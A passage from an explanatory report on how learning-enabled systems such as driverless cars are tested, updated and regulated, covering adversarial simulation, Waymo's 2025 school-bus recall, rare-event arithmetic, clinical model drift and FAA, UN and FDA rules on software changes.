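4. It repeats the process and keeps the change with the worst score.

The altered traffic raised the rate of collisions within five seconds by 376 percent, to almost five times what it had been. Developers then retrained the system on both the original data and the dangerous scenes, and the collision rate fell to 17.7 percent of cases. In Dietterich's chart, the rate before retraining is no higher than 35 percent, so the rate in the original traffic was at most about 7 percent. Even after retraining, collisions in the altered traffic were more than twice as common as they had been in the original traffic. Dietterich does not say how much additional rounds of retraining would help.

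AdvSim searches for the worst traffic it can find, so these figures are not collision rates for normal driving. To estimate the real risk, engineers can weight each simulated scene by P/Q, where P is its probability on the road and Q is its probability in the simulation. Suppose half of the simulated scenes contain a dangerous cut-in that happens on one real drive in 10,000, and half of those cut-ins end in a collision. The raw collision rate is 25 percent. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate on the road is 0.25 × 0.0002, or 0.00005.

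Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a directed search of this kind on software that detects runways. Dietterich reports that 57.2 percent of the search's samples were failures, compared with 0.6 percent of random samples, which gave engineers almost a hundred times as many failures to study. After weighting, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, which agrees with the random result. However, the estimate is accurate only if P is, and nobody knows P for a kind of vehicle that has not appeared yet.

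### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 scenarios and the old version fails 200 of them. A candidate update fixes 90 of those failures but introduces 30 new ones. That leaves 140 failures, 30 percent fewer, but one of the new ones might involve a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Engineers therefore have to examine each new failure before they accept the update.

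In ordinary cars, the number of variants adds to the work. Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* that developers have to check an update for every variant it affects. Ten optional features, each present or absent, give 1,024 possible variants. The automated tests that software companies run after each small change are often too narrow for functions that must meet high safety standards.

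Guissouma and colleagues propose specifying each component with a contract and verifying only what differs from the previous version or variant. They applied this method to three updates of an adaptive cruise control on a laboratory mock-up of a car's electronics. It avoids repeated work, but engineers have to know which other components a change can affect, and they can get this wrong, as the school-bus defect shows.

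### Trials and staged release

In a shadow-mode trial, the candidate runs without control authority while the current version drives, and engineers review the moments when the candidate would have acted differently. The comparison is reliable only up to the first important disagreement. If the candidate had been driving and had braked a second earlier, the vehicle behind would have reacted, so the traffic recorded after that point doesn't show what the candidate would have faced.

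Test pilots can let a new controller fly the aircraft and then take over if it misbehaves. The US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force did this with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew learned controllers in mock air combat with safety pilots aboard. By DARPA's count, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. This shows that developers can revise experimental flight software often when a pilot is there to take over, which passengers in a driverless taxi cannot do. The totals do not show how much of the changed code belonged to the learned parts, or how long engineers took to reverify a learned controller.

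A staged release limits how many people a faulty version can harm, but a short first stage detects only common faults. Suppose a fleet encounters 5,000 stopped school buses a week, and 5 percent of its vehicles receive the candidate update. Those vehicles would have about 250 of the encounters, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters would have only a 22 percent chance of appearing that week. After full release, it would appear about five times a week.

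Most cars now receive some updates over the air, through a wireless connection instead of at a workshop. According to Guissouma and colleagues, car makers usually issue releases every three months during development and every six months once production begins. Over-the-air updates let them deliver a repair as soon as it is ready. These updates also give attackers a new way to tamper with a car, for example by installing software that disables the brakes.

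The vehicle checks a digital signature to confirm who sent the update and that nobody has altered it. Uptane, an open-source framework, also keeps two separate stores on the server. One holds every software image, and the other determines which images a particular vehicle should receive. If the vehicle detects an error during installation, it can roll back to the previous version.

These measures ensure that the vehicle installs the software its developer intended, but a faulty release with a valid signature will still reach the whole fleet. Rolling it back later is possible but restores the faults it fixed. A new version also starts with no driving record of its own, and some safety-related updates need new legal approval.

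### The school-bus recall of December 2025

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Its software already had a feature to keep vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on to make room.

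The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so the defect came from its interaction with the new prediction method. A regression test that ended when the vehicle stopped would have missed it.

The first event that Waymo linked to the defect occurred on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through field monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a vehicle drove around the front of a bus and down its side, close to children getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led to a federal investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents were highly likely.

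In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. After validation, Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The process took 56 days from the first known event, 38 of them before the committee's decision, so faster diagnosis would have helped more than faster installation.

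Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, 23 days after the last vehicle had received the software fix. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

Other records make that account look incomplete. Austin's school district had received no reports from its bus drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The Atlanta incident led the district to review video from its bus cameras, and it found 20 violations, starting in the first week of classes in August. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May.

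Both counts start before Waymo's first known event, and Atlanta's starts before the August release, so some of the violations may have had another cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked whether the behaviour had been there all along, and whether other companies would know of similar violations before the public did.

### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo assured Austin's school district that it had updated the software. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district replied that five of the 19 violations it had counted by then came after that assurance. The rollout continued until 17 November, so some of the vehicles involved in those five may still have had the old version.

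That cannot explain the later cases. By mid-January 2026 the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By these counts, Austin had 14 violations in roughly eleven weeks of school before Waymo's assurance and ten in the ten weeks after it, which included the winter holidays. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson said that performance had improved materially since the update. The counts don't show whether it had, because they don't include how many buses the vehicles met.

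The most informative case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The vehicle sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash. These preliminary findings come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to enforce safety rules.

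The November fix stopped the software from ranking making way for a bus above staying stopped, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The vehicle's request for assistance also suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo had met the district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. This one kind of violation may therefore have had at least three causes: the vehicle's priorities, its recognition of the signals and its use of remote assistance.

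When NHTSA opened its query into the recall on 6 November 2026, most of the incidents it had identified dated from after the fix. This shows that the update did not end the problem, but not that violations became more frequent, because the period after the fix was much longer and schools were by then looking for them. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody noticing the violation, and schools close for the summer. NHTSA is still trying to establish what caused the incidents after the fix.

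### Restrictions while engineers look for a fix

Before it has a repair, a developer can reduce the risk by shrinking the ODD. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when school buses were running. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused.

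Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its vehicles were safer around school buses than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. The school district counted 24 by Waymo vehicles in about five months. Whether these figures support the company's claim depends on what share of the cars that met school buses were Waymo's. If it was one in 1,000, a proportional share of 10,000 violations would be ten a year, and Waymo's record would be worse than that of human drivers. At one in 100, the proportional share would be 100 a year, and Waymo's record would be better.

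In other cases, Waymo restricted operations. Its software could let vehicles drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. NHTSA reports that every affected vehicle had these interim measures by 20 April 2026, while the final repair was still in development. Another defect allowed vehicles to enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA.

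That November, California barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company then halted freeway driving across the United States, The Straits Times reported. Waymo also filed a recall for vehicles that might enter closed freeway lanes, again without a finished remedy. A restriction takes effect immediately and needs no new training data, but it protects people only until the company or a regulator lifts it.

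Waymo lost rides because of these restrictions, and it would also have lost rides by suspending service during school hours. Outsiders cannot tell how much the prospect of losing rides influenced its decision in Austin. A company can protect itself from such pressure by deciding in advance which indicator readings will trigger a restriction, and by giving the decision to people who aren't responsible for revenue.

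### Safety as control by organisations

The loop depends on people with enough time, money and authority to run it. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller has to keep a system safe despite disturbances. As Dietterich reads her work, the controller includes the organisations that build, operate and maintain the system, as well as regulators and elected officials. The disturbances include budget cuts and staff reductions as well as new objects on the road. Under such pressures, systems tend to gradually lose their safety margin.

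The loop has the same weaknesses as a brake controller with a poor sensor or a long delay. In Austin, the district's bus cameras recorded something that Waymo's own monitoring had at least partly missed. Faster releases do not help if the measurements that guide them are wrong. If a company halves its review team, clips wait longer and the whole loop slows down, even though the code is unchanged.

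Dietterich also draws on the idea that engineered systems are "robust yet fragile". Engineers who optimise a design for cost or weight protect it against known hazards but often leave it close to the limit of what is feasible. A new hazard can then push it over that limit. David Woods, who studies how complex systems cope with surprise, describes a resilient system as "poised to adapt".

For Dietterich, this means that design never finishes. After release, the developer should keep the whole design process, including the rejected alternatives, ready for engineers to resume when something unexpected happens. In practice, the developer would have to keep the simulators running, preserve old training data and software versions, and retain people who understand them. This costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, which is when managers are most likely to cut the funding.

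Woods's phrase does not come with a test, but a developer could devise one. The developer could insert a known fault into a simulated fleet without telling the review team, then time how long the team takes to notice the fault, find its cause and produce a version that passes the regression tests.

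## Rare events and changing conditions under each approach

The choice between runtime adaptation and lifecycle engineering depends largely on how often a situation gives a usable learning signal and how fast conditions change. A signal is usable if the software or an engineer can find out from it what the right response would have been. Engineers cannot learn from a situation that no vehicle has met, or release an update while a car is skidding.

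### One rare event in a large fleet

Suppose a vehicle meets a situation such as a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards once in a million hours of driving, and its driving software always mishandles it. One vehicle driven 3,000 hours a year would meet this situation on average about once every 333 years. A fleet of 10,000 such vehicles would drive 30 million hours a year and meet it about 30 times, or once every 12 days.

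Engineers start work after the first encounter and need 60 days to put a fix on every vehicle. (Waymo's school-bus update took 56 days from the first known event.) In those 60 days, the fleet meets the situation about five more times. If on-board mitigation, such as slowing down and leaving a wide margin, works nine times in ten, only about 0.5 of those encounters are unprotected. In general, the expected number of unprotected encounters during the delay is

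U = λHD(1 − q)

where λ is the number of encounters per vehicle-hour, H is the fleet's driving hours per day, D is the delay in days and q is the share of encounters that on-board mitigation handles. Cutting the delay from 60 days to 30 has the same effect as raising q from 0.90 to 0.95.

Runtime adaptation does badly here if each vehicle learns only from its own experience. The fleet would have about 150 encounters over five years, and all but about one would be the vehicle's first, so even a vehicle that learned perfectly from a single example would almost never get to use the lesson. Under lifecycle engineering, about six encounters would come before the fix and the other 144 after it.

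Vehicles could instead share what they learn with the whole fleet within minutes. If a vehicle learned the right lesson from one example, only the first encounter would be unprotected. But nobody would have checked the lesson, and a wrong one would reach 10,000 vehicles just as quickly.

### Failed fixes and small fleets

The results change if the first fix fails or the fleet is smaller. The table counts encounters after the one that reveals the problem. The fleet size, 3,791, is the number of robotaxis in Waymo's recall over flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026).

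| Fleet | Average wait for the first encounter | Further encounters before a working fix | Unprotected, if mitigation works nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vehicles | 12 days | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 vehicles, first fix fails | 12 days | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| 3,791 vehicles | 32 days | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 vehicles | 3.3 years | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A failed fix more than doubles the count because engineers discover the failure only when another vehicle meets the situation, and then need another 60 days. Effective mitigation can also delay that discovery. A developer that records only the encounters in which mitigation failed waits an average of four months for the next one, instead of 12 days. The developer should therefore record every encounter, including those in which mitigation worked.

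Field data can show within weeks that a fix is useless, but it takes longer to show that a fix fails occasionally. After a year with 30 encounters and no failures, the failure rate could still be about one encounter in ten, by the 3/n bound.

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that retraining may fail to remove a bad behaviour. Koopman gives the example of a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its vehicles to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single learned system covers most of the path from sensor data to driving. Such systems can acquire sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but it may be hard to work out which training data would correct a mistake. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo was able to trace its original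 school-bus defect to an interaction between two features.

The low figures for 100 vehicles are misleading, because each vehicle is as exposed as one in the larger fleet and stays exposed for longer. Over five years, more than half of the small fleet's expected encounters would happen before a fix, compared with about 4 percent for the fleet of 10,000. A small operator therefore depends more on mitigation and on other companies' experience. In his 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman recommended that companies share data on scenarios and obstacles.

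### Encounters that come together

The formula gives an average, which is a poor guide if many vehicles meet the same problem at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives floods, blizzards, Halloween costumes, clock changes and coordinated attacks as examples. Such events undermine the assumption that losses will be small between the first failure and the fix.

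If all 30 of a year's encounters happened in one afternoon, during a storm, no update could arrive in time for any of them. Mitigation that works nine times in ten would leave about three unprotected. It would leave more if it relied on remote assistants who had to deal with all 30 vehicles at once. Waymo's assistants had to deal with many vehicles at once during the San Francisco power cut.

A developer can respond faster by restricting the ODD. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo imposed its restrictions for flooded roads on 20 April 2026, the day of the first incident. In the example with 10,000 vehicles, cutting the delay from 60 days to one would reduce the expected number of further encounters from 4.9 to 0.08. Restrictions work only if the company can tell where or when the hazard is likely to occur. Weather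 forecasts and maps help predict floods, but they don't help predict when a vehicle will encounter a pickup under tow.

### The heavy-tail argument

The fleet in the example has one problem, which the fix removes, but a real fleet has many. Koopman argues that their number may limit what fixing them one by one can achieve. In his 2018 talk, he compared two hypothetical sets of unsafe surprises. In both, a vehicle meets a surprise once per million miles on average, and the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every kind that appears.

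| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | Almost all, about ten times each | 1 percent |
| Average miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Miles needed to halve the rate of surprises | 69 million | 69 billion |

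The last row follows from the same assumptions. If there are K kinds and each occurs r times per mile, the chance that a given kind remains unseen after M miles is e^(−rM). The total rate after fixing is therefore

Kre^(−rM)

which halves when M = ln(2)/r. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was covering in autumn 2025, halving the rate would take eight months with 100 kinds and more than 660 years with 100,000. Koopman and colleagues conclude that removing even many defects from such a large pool "does not materially improve things".

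The conclusion depends on which set is closer to reality, and a developer can get some idea by counting repeats. The first 100 surprises would include about 37 repeats if there were 100 kinds, but probably none if there were 100,000.

Real surprises are likely to be a mixture of common and rare kinds. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), on Koopman's blog, suggests that about 10 percent of the kinds cause 90 percent of the problems. Fixing that 10 percent would make the vehicle ten times better, but progress would then slow sharply. Rapid early improvement is therefore weak evidence against a heavy tail. A long stretch without new surprises doesn't prove that none remain, since finding more may have become too expensive.

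The argument is about how fast a system improves and leaves open whether it is already safe enough. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo says its vehicles are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million miles. A system can have a low crash rate like this and still have a heavy tail. The mileage is also less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to compare deaths.

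A heavy tail also does not favour learning on each vehicle. If nearly every surprise is new to the whole fleet, it is new to the individual vehicle too, so the vehicle has to respond well the first time.

### Three replies

One fix may cover a whole family of surprises. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from observed data helps, but how much it helps depends on the size of the families. If each fix covers 50 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, the average distance between surprises after a billion miles is 1.65 million miles, compared with 1.01 million if each fix covers only one kind. If each fix covers 1,000 kinds, there are in effect only 100 kinds, and fixing them one by one works.

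Some mistakes have a general cause. The *Coverage Driven Metrics* post describes a test vehicle in Australia that misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. Engineers who removed that assumption might also improve the vehicle's response to a leaping deer. Other cases look alike but differ in a detail that changes the right response. Koopman's example is a person with one hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, then go when the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

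In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Mobileye describes its own tools, which use semantic reasoning and generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. In another post, *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, Mobileye analyses a simplified network and conjectures that learning would scale even worse in deeper ones. The main uncertainty is still how many kinds of rare failure a typical fix covers.

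Developers can simulate a billion miles without endangering anyone. Simulation can replace real driving for testing the vehicle's responses, but not for exposing it to situations that nobody thought of. A simulator without kangaroos, for example, would never have revealed the distance error.

Human-driven cars could supply some of the exposure. In a year, a million cars recording 10,000 miles each would cover 10 billion miles, enough to encounter about 10 percent of the 100,000 kinds. The recordings are most useful if those cars have the same sensors as the automated ones, which is expensive. Once engineers know roughly which conditions are dangerous, they can use a directed search, as in the runway-detection tests.

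**Broad fallbacks.** A fallback that handles nine surprises in ten cuts the rate of unprotected surprises tenfold, however many kinds there are. Koopman regards remote assistants as the main fallback of this type and sets out four requirements:

- The vehicle has to know when to ask for help, which is difficult because learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
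- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
- The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, since the vehicle often cannot detect them.

If each requirement held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, assistants would resolve about 81 percent of surprises. The average distance between unresolved surprises would rise from one million miles to 5.4 million. That is a much larger gain than fixing surprises one by one over a billion miles would achieve if there were 100,000 kinds of surprise. In the January 2026 school-bus case, the vehicle asked for help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

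Koopman expects that fixing enough edge cases to do without assistants will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. This judgement depends on the real distribution of surprises, which nobody has measured. Broad fallbacks are worth having even if the judgement is wrong, because they also protect people while engineers fix ordinary problems.

### Road grip that changes in seconds

When the road in the running example turns from asphalt to packed snow, the vehicle has plenty of data but must adapt quickly, so an update after 60 days would come far too late.

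The vehicle has to estimate grip on board. A simple estimator moves its estimate μ̂ towards each new measurement z:

dμ̂/dt = (z − μ̂)/τ

where τ sets how slowly it responds. When the true value drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the error after t seconds is 0.6e^(−t/τ). With τ = 0.2 seconds, the estimate comes within 0.05 of the truth in half a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h covers 7 metres. With τ = 2 seconds, it takes five seconds and 69 metres. A fast estimator also passes on more measurement noise, so the vehicle may slow down for no reason.

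Wheel measurements give a useful estimate of friction only when the tyres are using much of the available grip. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of only 0.1, which both asphalt and packed snow can provide, so it may not distinguish them. A cautious starting speed therefore matters as much as a fast friction estimator.

None of this requires the vehicle to learn new weights, and engineers can test the estimator and the speed rule before release. A learned classifier may have more trouble with conditions missing from its training data. Koopman imagines training data with one cluster from dry roads and another from wet roads. The model might arbitrarily treat a damp road as dry or wet, and it would have no basis for responding to ice. Engineers can add data from damp and icy roads when they train the next version, while on-board estimation handles the ice the vehicle is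 on now.

A fixed rule is not always enough, because damage can change how an aircraft responds to its controls, and the controller itself may then have to change within seconds. The F/A-18 flights support bounded adaptation for some of these changes.

### Drift over weeks or months

Slower changes leave time for both approaches. Suppose driving habits shift gradually, and the share of cars leaving their predicted regions rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The developer releases a new model every 13 weeks, trained on data that are eight weeks old at release. The excess miss rate is 0.8 points just after a release and 2.1 points just before the next. If the planner has enough margin for 2.1 points, scheduled releases are sufficient and engineers can test each one. Otherwise, the vehicle could recalibrate its regions on board.

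Anyone correcting a drift first needs to know its cause. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini point out in *Meets Expectations* that better weather can hide a deteriorating sensor. For example, a camera with an undamaged lens might detect pedestrians at 20 metres in 90 percent of frames in winter and 96 percent in summer. If scratches on the lens during the spring lower the rate by five percentage points, the summer rate is still 91 percent, so the camera appears to have improved.

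Borth and colleagues compare performance with what they would expect under the given conditions. They use a Bayesian network, a model of how probable causes and effects are given one another, to link the weather, the lens, the electronics and the detector. If the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, the software can also check whether it should already have detected the same person at 20 metres. Comparing vehicles across the fleet helps too, since a decline in performance suggests a fault if it affects one vehicle and a change in the world if it affects all of them.

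The demonstrations use simulated images, so they don't establish how often the method would find the right cause on real roads. Identifying the cause still matters for runtime adaptation. If a detector's lens is scratched, replacing the lens is better than adapting to the scratch, which might mask the damage until it becomes too severe to correct.

### Evidence from clinical prediction models

Medicine offers direct comparisons of updating strategies because patients and treatments change over the years and hospitals record patient outcomes. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a study by Davis and colleagues of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. They compared three policies over six years: leaving the model fixed, retraining it every year, and updating it only when monitoring showed a need.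 The fixed model came to overestimate risk. The monitored model was the best calibrated, meaning its predicted risks best matched the observed rates, and it needed only one retraining and two recalibrations.

Updating a model on too little data can make it worse. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a fixed score and several ways of updating it on surveys from 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen person who had attempted suicide scored higher than a randomly chosen person who had not. Refitting the whole model to 250 new responses lowered that probability by about 0.04 in every survey.

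This is probably because the 250 responses typically included only 19 to 27 attempts. With so few attempts, even a correction to the overall risk level would be unreliable. Its random error would be about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which is larger than the error it would correct, since models trained on one survey were off by at most 0.16 in the next. With 4,000 responses, the random error would fall to about 0.05.

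Training on more recent data did not reliably help either. The 2019 model underestimated the risk in 2021, and the 2021 model overestimated it in 2023. The drift had changed direction, so the newest model was not the most accurate on later data.

Recalibration alone may be enough if the model still ranks patients correctly. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review, finds that in this case it can often restore calibration about as well as a larger revision. If the ranking has deteriorated, the model may need retraining. *Learning from drops* adds that researchers should change less of the model when they have less new data.

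Some updates bring no measurable improvement. *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* rebuilt two models of an antibiotic's side effects with newer data. It found no significant difference from the originals but adopted the new versions anyway. With samples of only 380 and 114 patients, it could have missed a modest difference. In a safety-critical system, such an update would give up part of the evidence supporting the old version for no demonstrated gain.

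Monitoring can also miss problems that affect only a small group. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes current practice as maintaining one model for all patients. If a group makes up 2 percent of patients and its error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A monitor that tracks the average could easily miss this, just as a vehicle's average performance can hide a problem on snow.

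A successful model can also make the data used to train its successor misleading. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 40 percent risk of death, and prompt treatment halves that risk, so 20 die. A new model trained on those outcomes without accounting for the treatment would estimate the risk for such patients at 20 percent, and might stop flagging them. A vehicle could make the same error if it slows down for an unfamiliar object, avoids a collision and then learns to treat the object as harmless. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that frequent updates can introduce new biases, although fixed models also lose validity as patients and practice change.

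These comparisons do not include a model that changes itself after every patient, and clinical models are far smaller than driving networks. The comparisons support monitoring a fixed model and making the smallest change that restores its performance. They also suggest that onboard updating is most likely to work when the update is a small recalibration and many reliable outcomes arrive quickly.

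### Matching the approach to the change

No single approach suits every change, and the strength of the evidence varies as much as the recommendation.

| Kind of change | Learning signal | Approach the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road grip changes in seconds | Many measurements a second during firm braking | On-board estimation, with a response fixed at release | Physics and timing |
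| Sudden damage alters how an aircraft responds | Continuous tracking error | Adaptive controller within verified limits | Flight tests with simulated failures |
| Gradual drift, with outcomes visible in seconds | Thousands of outcomes a day | On-board recalibration within limits, or scheduled releases | Theory; little field evidence |
| Gradual drift, with few or late outcomes | Perhaps a few dozen informative cases | Fixed model with monitoring; engineers recalibrate first and retrain if necessary | Clinical comparisons |
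| A sensor deteriorates | Comparison with expected performance and with other vehicles | Repair or replacement | Simulated examples |
| One kind of rare event, large fleet | Tens of encounters a year across the fleet | Lifecycle engineering, with on-board mitigation until the fix arrives | Calculation; Waymo's recalls show that fixes can fail |
| One kind of rare event, small fleet | Years between encounters | Mitigation, shared data and a narrower ODD | Calculation |
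| Very many kinds of rare event | Almost no repeats | Broad fallbacks, and fixes that generalise | Koopman's argument; real distribution unknown |
| A storm or power cut affects many vehicles at once | Many encounters before any fix | Immediate restriction of the ODD, and fallbacks tested across the fleet | Waymo's flood restrictions and the San Francisco power cut |

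## Which changes regulators require to be assessed again

When a regulator approves a learning-enabled system, the evidence describes the system as it was on the day of approval. The regulator can handle later changes in one of three ways. It can require a fresh assessment of every change, approve a range of changes in advance along with the tests each must pass, or approve a system that changes itself. In the third case, the regulator has to assess the learning process, because nobody yet knows what the system will learn.

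Suppose engineers retrain the example vehicle's perception network on a winter's recordings of icy streets. If the regulator assesses every change, the developer can't release the new network until the regulator has assessed it. If the regulator has already approved a plan for retraining on new weather, the developer runs the agreed tests and releases the network. If the regulator has approved the learning itself, the vehicle can update its own weights on the road without a release.

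### Assessing every change

Aviation comes closest to assessing every change. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, separates learned AI, which stays the same in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can establish the safety of learned AI while designing the aircraft. It can later train a better version on data from service, but must put each new version through safety assurance. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but says engineers still need new methods of showing compliance.

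One difficulty is traceability. In conventional avionics, engineers can trace each part of the software to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft has to do. The FAA notes that they can't do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. So they have no simple way to show that retraining affected only one function, which makes it hard to limit reassessment to the part that changed.

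The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for this work, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Its first issue will cover only offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers and the model does not change in operation. Aviation's design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Developers could use the standard for functions no higher than level C, whose failure could be major but not hazardous or catastrophic.

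The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and unqualified, but neither description stays accurate for long if the model changes during a flight.

The committees had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish a study by the end of June 2027 on what reinforcement learning would require.

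Road vehicles have a looser version of the same rule. Under UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's procedures for managing software updates, then certifies them for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record what changed and check whether it affects a system with type approval (official approval of a vehicle design) or anything else needed for safe driving. If the update affects an approved characteristic, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for more tests.

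An identification number links the software to its approval. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, this number is the R157SWIN. The manufacturer can update the music player without changing the number, but needs a new one if a change in how the vehicle brakes leads to a new or extended approval.

Every update therefore gets an assessment, but the authority sees only the updates that the manufacturer considers relevant. The manufacturer can misjudge which ones are. Before Waymo's school-bus recall, for instance, few people would have expected that changing how a vehicle predicts other drivers' intentions could make it stop waiting for a school bus.

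Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version. A vehicle that adjusted its own model weights would not receive a package, so the regulation does not clearly apply to it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and need no federal approval before they release an update. NHTSA investigates afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, so it depends heavily on reports from vehicles in service.

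Under NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting, as amended in June 2025, companies must report serious crashes involving automated driving systems within five days. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000. The form has a field for the software version, but this would help investigators less if each vehicle's software had changed differently.

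The order covers only crashes, so a vehicle that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a report, even if this happens repeatedly. UN Regulation 157 goes further by also requiring manufacturers to report potential safety gaps they discover through field monitoring. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which a working party approved in draft in January 2026, also requires a safety case and in-service monitoring.

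### Approving a range of changes beforehand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a developer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For a learned model, that could mean a submission every time engineers retrain it. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. If a later change follows an approved plan, the developer can release it without another submission.

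The FDA set out what it expects for devices with AI in guidance that it completed in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- A description of the modifications, which states what the developer intends to change. One modification might be to retrain a tumour detector on images from a new make of scanner.
- A modification protocol, which explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It also sets the acceptance criteria that the new version has to meet.
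- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, and of the modifications in combination.

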